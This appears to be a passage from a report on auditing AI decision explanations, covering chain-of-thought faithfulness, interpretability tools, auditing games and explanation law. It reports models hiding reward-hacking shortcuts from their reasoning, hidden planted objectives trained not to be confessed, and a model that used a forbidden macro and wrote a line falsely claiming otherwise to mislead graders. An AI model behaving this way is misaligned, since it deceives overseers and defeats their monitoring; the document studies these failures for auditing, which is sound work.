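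In the first, a model analysed computer code for security flaws. Li and colleagues found modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected what the model was computing. When they altered an internal signal associated with spotting a flaw, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. But a jury of three language models judged the same analyses poorly, even when given the correct answer. It graded 42% of them correctly, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 wrong analyses. It approved one that claimed a buffer overflow which couldn't happen, apparently because the explanation was coherent.

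An insurer that uses a second AI to check the first one's refusals could have the same problem. The first AI's reasoning might accurately record the medical mistake that led to a refusal, and the checker might accept that reasoning because it sounds right.

In the second experiment, a prompt said that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and a monitor had to recognise when this had swayed the model. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but comparing the model's answers with the correct ones would have worked equally well, so the result doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped. Li and colleagues also couldn't find a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the change. Most of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but this doesn't prove that they describe how the expert's opinion affected the answer.

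They propose that anyone who relies on a chain of thought should publish a short statement of what they claim, which text they examined, and which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed. On their evidence, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but shouldn't show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. An insurer could likewise send files with suspicious reasoning to a clinician, but shouldn't quote that reasoning in refusal letters as the reason for a decision until someone has tested it.

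A good score on a faithfulness test isn't enough for such a statement either, because the test may be faulty. *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, May 2026) checked such tests against known answers. An auditor who receives a faithfulness score should ask what the test changed, what it counted as success, and whether anyone has tried the test on a model whose real reasons were known.

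### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also change what a model's reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests without making it work.

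The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty worked. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

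This was one small run, and the resulting model was not part of any product. Google also did a similar run that hid the reasoning from the process that assigned the penalty, and there the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the penalty itself probably taught the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

An auditor should therefore ask the developer, and any insurer or agency that trained the model further:

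- Did any reward or penalty depend on the reasoning text, even by accident, and how did they check?
- Could the people or models that graded the answers also see the reasoning?
- Did they train the model on explanations that staff had written for past decisions? These may teach it what an acceptable refusal sounds like, whatever actually decided the case.
- How did the results of faithfulness tests change between the start and end of training?

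A buyer may not be able to get these answers from a large AI company. It can at least find out what its own staff did, and treat a model's written reasoning as weaker evidence when the model's training history is unknown.

### Reasoning outside the text

Some designs let a model do more reasoning in its activations before it writes anything down. An ordinary language model passes each word through its layers of computation once, while a looped model passes it through the same layers several times. One looped model has 48 layers and normally uses them four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer model.

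Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) doubled the number of loops from four to eight in two small models and repeated a version of the hint test (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). When the prompt told the smaller model to hide its use of the hint, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. Scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. Looped models weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although that comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in training.

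In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes when it does reason. The press has suggested that the model uses a looped design, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. That could explain the decrease, but so could ordinary progress, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps. Google likewise described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative.

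Whatever the cause, an insurer that switches to a newer model may get more accurate decisions, but the model's written reasoning may be less useful as evidence.

### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman want AI companies to report five things with each major model:

| Subject | What the company would provide |
|---|---|
| Access | The raw reasoning, for qualified outsiders, with enough detail about the design to check whether the model needs to reason in text |
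| Readability | An average rating from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| Faithfulness | Results of several kinds of test, from before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions that the monitor misses |
| Added value | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone |

Checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful takes several tests, because each finds a different problem. Hint tests check for reasons made up after the fact. Cutting or altering the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning shows whether the exact wording carries hidden information. If it does, performance should drop.

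The proposal is realistic in that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has already reported each of its five items. But none of them has reported all five, and their methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Access to raw reasoning is the hardest item to get, because competitors could use the reasoning to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers.

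Disclosure alone may not change much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its lower monitorability, which drew a lot of criticism. The five items also concern dangerous behaviour in general, so a favourable report wouldn't show that an insurer's refusal letters are true, though an unfavourable one would be a good reason to test the letters more thoroughly.

### Testing a stated reason

An auditor with no access to the model's internals or training can still treat each stated reason as a hypothesis, edit that fact in the case file and run the case again. It's the method Bürger and colleagues used, and it works on refusal letters as well as on chains of thought:

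1. Collect files that the system refused for the same stated reason, and note what should happen if that reason is true.
2. Run the unedited files again. The auditor chose them because the system had refused them, so it will probably approve a few the second time.
3. Reword an unimportant sentence in each file, to see how many decisions change by chance.
4. Correct the stated fact and nothing else. Every document that mentions it has to agree, or the system may react to the contradiction.
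5. In fresh copies, change facts that the reasoning doesn't mention, starting with those that the rules exclude.
6. Change the stated fact and the most influential unstated one together.

Suppose an insurer's system refuses 100 requests for a $30,000 treatment, and the reasoning in each says that a required scan report is missing. The coverage rules don't mention price. The auditor runs each version of each file once:

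| Version of the file | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 92 |
| Unimportant sentence reworded | 90 |
| Scan report added | 78 |
| Price lowered to $3,000 | 41 |
| Patient's age changed from 80 to 50 | 88 |
| Scan report added and price lowered | 9 |

Adding the missing report prevents only 14 of the 92 refusals, while lowering the price prevents 51, so at least 55% of the refusals depended on the price. If the reasoning lists price as a factor in only 3 of the 92, it usually omits the main influence on these decisions. The small differences from rewording the sentence and changing the patient's age could be due to chance.

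The stated reason was still valid under the rules, because the report was missing. Checking the reasoning against the policy would therefore not have exposed the problem. When the treatment cost $3,000, the system approved 59 requests without the report, so it was enforcing the requirement mainly for expensive treatments.

If a file has two faults and either is enough for a refusal, correcting one changes nothing, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Editing both, as in the last row, avoids this common mistake by revealing their combined effect. The number of combinations grows quickly as candidate facts are added, so the auditor should start with facts whose use would be unlawful, break the rules or profit the owner.

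Large-scale experiments that edit prompts automatically can help find influential facts that the auditor wouldn't think to edit. The method also needs enough files, because a model may react to an odd phrase that occurs in only one of them. A hundred files are plenty to detect an effect as large as that of the price in this example, but Bürger and colleagues sampled thousands of answers for some files to detect fairly small effects.

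If the insurer doesn't fix the system, its letters will keep telling doctors to send the missing scan report. In this example, a doctor who sent it would still get a refusal nearly four times out of five.

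## Looking inside a language model

An auditor can discover that price drives an insurer's refusals by editing case files, but only if the auditor thinks to edit the price. Editing also cannot directly answer some questions, such as whether the model represents a file as a possible test. An auditor with white-box access can look for clues in the model's activations. For every word or piece of a word that a language model processes, each of its dozens of layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers usually call an activation. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers have built tools that translate or change them.

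### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few recurring patterns, called features. The method rests on a hypothesis that Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarise: a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts. The autoencoder approximates an activation *h* as

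$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_k f_k \, d_k$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the pattern of numbers for feature *k*, and *f<sub>k</sub>* is how strongly that feature is present. A common form of training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and *b* is zero. The autoencoder has learned three features: "price" is (1, 0), "age" is (0, 1) and "missing document" is (0.6, 0.8). It can produce (3, 4) from 3 units of price and 4 of age, or from 5 units of missing document. Both combinations reproduce the activation exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty (5 rather than 7), so the auditor will read "missing document". That reading is right only if the model uses few features at a time.

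The features also start without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can predict where a feature appears and still describe something that only often occurs alongside it. The auditor receives a list of labels and strengths for each word, and still has to find out whether the labels are right and whether any of those features affected the decision.

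### Describing activations in words

Researchers make an activation oracle by training a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million training examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to guess the words before or after a passage. The oracle receives the question and the activations but not the text that produced them.

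One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. That is impressive for a single question, but the oracle was still usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words, so the oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't reassuring either.

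The auditor's question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model is refusing a treatment because of its price may only be making a plausible guess. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by describing an activation without being asked a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to train on. Training instead rewards the first copy for writing text that lets the second rebuild the original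 activation.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a good deal of each activation survives translation into English and back. The English can still be false. For example, one NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a mention of a particular chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more reliable. But they could check only the claims about the text, not those about what the model was doing with it.

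Šekrst and Geld think this problem is more fundamental than occasional mistakes. In their example, a description says that a state appears when the model writes apologetic words and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may be able to rebuild the activation from the part about apologetic words alone. Deleting the claim about the model's purpose, or replacing it with a false one, might then hardly change the score. An NLA can therefore identify an internal state correctly while misdescribing what the state does, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

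In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead of for rebuilding a single one. This limited the growth of false claims during training on three families of models. NLAs also take a lot of computation because they write about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation. Running one on every word of a text becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, so an auditor with a long medical file has to choose which parts to examine.

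### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. A researcher calculates the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adds that difference to the activations on a new prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to choose the change. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference Δ to the original activation:

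$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The setting *α* controls the strength of the steering. When it was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but this is much better evidence than the description alone, because if the description were wrong, steering would probably not have changed the rhyme as predicted.

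Even so, successful steering doesn't prove what the model's internal state was. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had seen an instruction implying a reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steering the model to match produced more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the model had a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may have acted like a new instruction, and that it would have the same effect whether the model had a belief or only a tendency towards certain outputs.

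| Tool | What the auditor receives | What the auditor must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled features and their strengths at each word | Whether the labels are right, and whether the features affected the decision |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | Whether the answer comes from the activations or is a guess |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A short description of one activation | Which claims are true, and what the state does |
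| Steering | The model's behaviour after a push | What the push represents, and whether the model uses that state when nobody pushes |

### AuditBench

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model, so the right answer is known. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such games to compare tools in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Some, such as flattery, showed up in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain contexts. They made 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods, by teaching each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to disclose the behaviour.

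The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each tool got 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 runs across all tools and models.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was a black-box tool. It used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Outside the usual chat format, that model was more likely to reveal what it had learned to hide. Auditors can use this tool without access to the model's internals, but they need an interface that accepts text outside the chat format, which an insurer's chat product may not offer.

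The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and a method that converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words. NLAs did not exist publicly yet. How much the tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with a white-box tool |
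|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. With the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

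The planted behaviour closest to discrimination was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

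### Why good evidence went to waste

Several tools produced informative output when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but they didn't help the agent much, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where the basic version of plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. The more successful version generated the prompts automatically, so the agent had less to do.

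Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the agent spent its time investigating these false admissions. Its overall success rate was 22.3% with honesty steering, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat. A set of ready-made test conversations had a similar effect. Agents that read summaries of these conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that didn't.

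Sometimes the agent had the right clue but couldn't turn it into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. An auditor of a treatment-approval system could have the same trouble with a feature labelled "cost of care", which might reflect a secret spending limit or just a bill in the file.

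The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a better one would probably waste less. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that planting a single behaviour changes a narrow set of activations, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that arose during ordinary training.

### A hidden objective found without the training data

Internal tools have done better in other games. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the same model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide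 doing so.

Agents with an NLA could find the cause without the training data, which earlier automated investigators had relied on. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of the scoring software. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected it to the other biases, and they didn't reliably improve the agents' success.

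This is the strongest controlled result for internal tools so far, because outside auditors will rarely see a company's training data. The result depended on which layer of the model the researchers examined. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. NLAs also didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

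### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether the tools help to explain behaviour that arises naturally. They first needed reliable evidence of causes, which they collected with an automated procedure called CHIVE:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have Claude pick out surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
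3. Have an AI investigator edit the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways, run each version 30 times and count how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. Given 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The programmer had named the parameters "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

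Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The predictor could consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table shows how often it gave a higher likelihood to an edit that did change the behaviour substantially than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The test used 1,294 proposed edits, all for Gemma.

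| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The results were similar for a second, smaller model, and they didn't improve when the researchers varied the number of consultations or had another AI optimise the prompts overnight.

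The tools did improve some predictions and worsen others. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which can't write text, as the best small model for a chatbot. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference. In another case, Gemma had filled in a streaming channel name, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. Gemma had copied it from a default setting in the prompt, but the NLA descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

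Tool outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Of the 479 effective edits that Karvonen and colleagues examined, the NLA descriptions consulted by the predictor stated the cause for only 3 (0.6%). This may explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret stands out in the activations because it doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt. If an insurer's file contains the price of a treatment, the activations will probably reflect the price whether or not it affects the decision.

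The result has limits. The predictor could only read activations, because steering them would have come close to running the edit itself. Both main target models were small compared with those insurers can buy. The test also covered only one kind of question, whether an edit would change a particular behaviour, and anyone who can run the model can answer that directly. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $2. An auditor who wants to know whether price causes refusals should therefore change the price and rerun the model. For questions that no edit can settle, the result is a reason to be cautious about the tools, because they failed on questions whose answers could be checked.

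### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Audit reports can also misuse internal evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had an AI auditor write reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. It wrote about each passage ten times, each time with a different package of evidence, for a total of 600 reports. Some packages contained output from tools for looking inside a second model that had processed the passage. The auditor was not told that one package contained internal evidence from a different case.

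Human reviewers scored four of the ten versions from 1 to 5. A high score is good in every column except the last.

| Evidence the auditor received | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
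| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case, 39 were largely correct about the policy but still misused the evidence badly. The auditor could read the passage, so it reached sensible conclusions but cited irrelevant material to support them. Only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The auditor cited 96% of the sparse autoencoder entries when they came from the wrong case and 93% when they came from the right one, so it was apparently not checking whether they were relevant.

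The experiment used two small models, and the evidence labelled as an activation explanation was a stand-in, not the output of a real oracle. The experiment doesn't show that a human auditor would be fooled. The packages with both kinds of evidence were the most useful on average, but they were also much larger, so combining the two may not be what made them useful. An insurer could still easily copy the control. Before relying on a report about a patient's refusal, it could give the auditor another patient's internal evidence and see whether the conclusions or the stated confidence change.

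### Developers' pre-release reviews

Anthropic already uses tools for looking inside models when it reviews them before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating one such user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the message suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have seen the fault but might not have known which data to fix.

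In a review of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a kind of programming shortcut) after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Its written output didn't explain the line, but descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) described it as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

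NLAs can also help auditors detect when a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA descriptions of 50 words from each Opus 4.6 response they sampled, and counted a response if any description suggested that the model knew it was in a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they counted more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The figure for real coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions, both about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. An auditor could use the method to compare two batches of invented patient files, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test. On one set, the NLA descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's written responses did.

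Some of these discoveries may not have needed internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from the NLA research, including the language switching, and asked for likely causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. A developer could easily have checked three guesses against the training data. That is harder for an outside auditor without access to the data. The objection also doesn't apply to cases like the macro, where reviewers might not have known there was anything to explain.

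The newest results, from November 2026, show progress on some of these weaknesses. Bazzani and Mossing improved NLAs by letting them draw on many layers and on earlier words, and by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. Most scores rose, including the accuracy of claims about the text, but the score for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer did not. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case better descriptions won't help.

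NLA descriptions were more successful at revealing facts that a model picks up but doesn't report. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essays. The much larger Opus 4.8 did well from the essays alone. A treatment-approval model might likewise pick up a patient's native language from a letter in the file, although no form records it. If the NLA descriptions mentioned it, the auditor would know to rewrite the letter in a native speaker's English and run the case again.

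## How much explanation is enough before deployment

No tool yet explains a language model's decisions reliably, and an insurer that wants to launch a treatment-approval system won't wait for one that does. It has to decide whether the explanations it can offer now are good enough. Scholars have defended four main answers, and they disagree mostly about what an explanation is for.

### Four answers

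Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read. She points out that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend, draws on more than 130 inputs, yet a three-line rule about age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well. Rudin proposes a narrower rule than her title suggests, that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally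 well.

The philosopher Alex John London would accept good evidence of results without an explanation. He notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. They once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed certain to prevent sudden deaths, until a 1989 trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly prefer thorough testing across hospitals and groups of patients to explanations such as heat maps. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but the doctor still has to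 guess what the model found there, and may guess something reassuring.

Selbst and Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that an explanation should show why a rule is a good one. Suppose a lender offers better rates to people who charge their phones overnight. That rule is easy to understand, but you can't tell from reading it whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document what they chose to predict, which data they used, and what they considered and rejected.

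The remaining answer is that an explanation is enough if the person refused can use it to contest the decision. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that besides an invitation to appeal, people need to be able to identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

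### Where each answer fails

The pneumonia model with the odd asthma curve supports Rudin's argument. Old records would have confirmed that its predictions were accurate, so without a trial, only someone who read the curve could have seen the danger. A trial would have revealed it by harming patients with asthma. Most evidence of results before deployment comes from old records like these.

The comparison with medicines is also weaker for AI systems used outside medicine. A pill contains the same chemical in every city, but a benefit model's effects depend on local records and on what caseworkers do with its flags. Doctors usually see whether a patient recovers, whereas an agency rarely learns what happened to someone it wrongly turned away. Patients can also decline a medicine, an option that people assessed by a benefit model may not have.

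London's answer is strongest where no readable model performs well. If a language model wrongly refuses 2% of valid treatment requests and a readable checklist wrongly refuses 8%, requiring the checklist would deny treatment to six more of every hundred patients with valid requests. Rudin's proposal doesn't cover this case, since the two don't perform equally well. Her argument is convincing for a benefit model with 15 inputs, but much less so for a system that has to read a 40-page medical file.

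The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted health costs well. The problem was that someone had chosen costs as the target, and neither readability nor a good record of predictions would have exposed this fault. The documentation that Selbst and Barocas propose would have drawn attention to that choice. Even a well-justified rule can hide bad decisions, though. It was sensible for the hypothetical insurer to require a scan report, but its system enforced that requirement mainly for expensive treatments.

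Contesting a decision works best for mistakes about one person. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's debts, even a readable, accurate and well-justified model will wrongly turn her down, and she may be the only one who can notice. But she can't see patterns across thousands of other files, and many people never appeal. When someone needs urgent treatment, even a successful appeal may come too late.

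### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly follow the last of these approaches and give people rights they can use to challenge a result.

| Law | What a person can get | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | An account of how a fully automated decision used her data, and human review | Mostly on request, after the decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation of an automated credit assessment, and human review | On request, after the assessment |
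| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision |
| US Regulation B | The main reasons for refusing credit | After the refusal |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | A notice that the software is in use | Before the decision |
| | A description of the software's role, correction of wrong data, and human review | After an adverse decision |

The leading European case concerns an Austrian customer and her credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The phone contract she wanted would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), and Bauer and colleagues add that she later obtained a score showing very good credit. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union says the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so a plausible reason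 that played no part in the score would not be enough. Mondaq reports that a company also can't simply hand over a complex formula or algorithm, because few customers could understand one. The court suggests telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

If a company claims that explaining a decision would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine the material in private and decide what the person affected by the decision may see, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains.

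These rights cover decisions that software makes alone, though the court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if the lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. Another would let companies refuse requests for data from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. This could affect people who want an explanation to sue.

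Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in that it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It provides for "clear and meaningful explanations", in the text that Bauer and colleagues quote. However, it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. But member states had to apply the credit directive from November 20, 2026.

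In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. "You failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not specific enough, and the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time, so she learns which fact mattered but not what would have changed the result.

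Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position* (2026) that no current explanation method can meet such requirements for language models in finance. They cite controlled experiments in which a model acknowledged the biasing feature in only 1 of 426 answers. Because the experimenters planted the bias, the figure may be less extreme for ordinary credit decisions, but a lender that copies a language model's stated reasons into its notices is still taking a serious legal risk.

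### Colorado's new law

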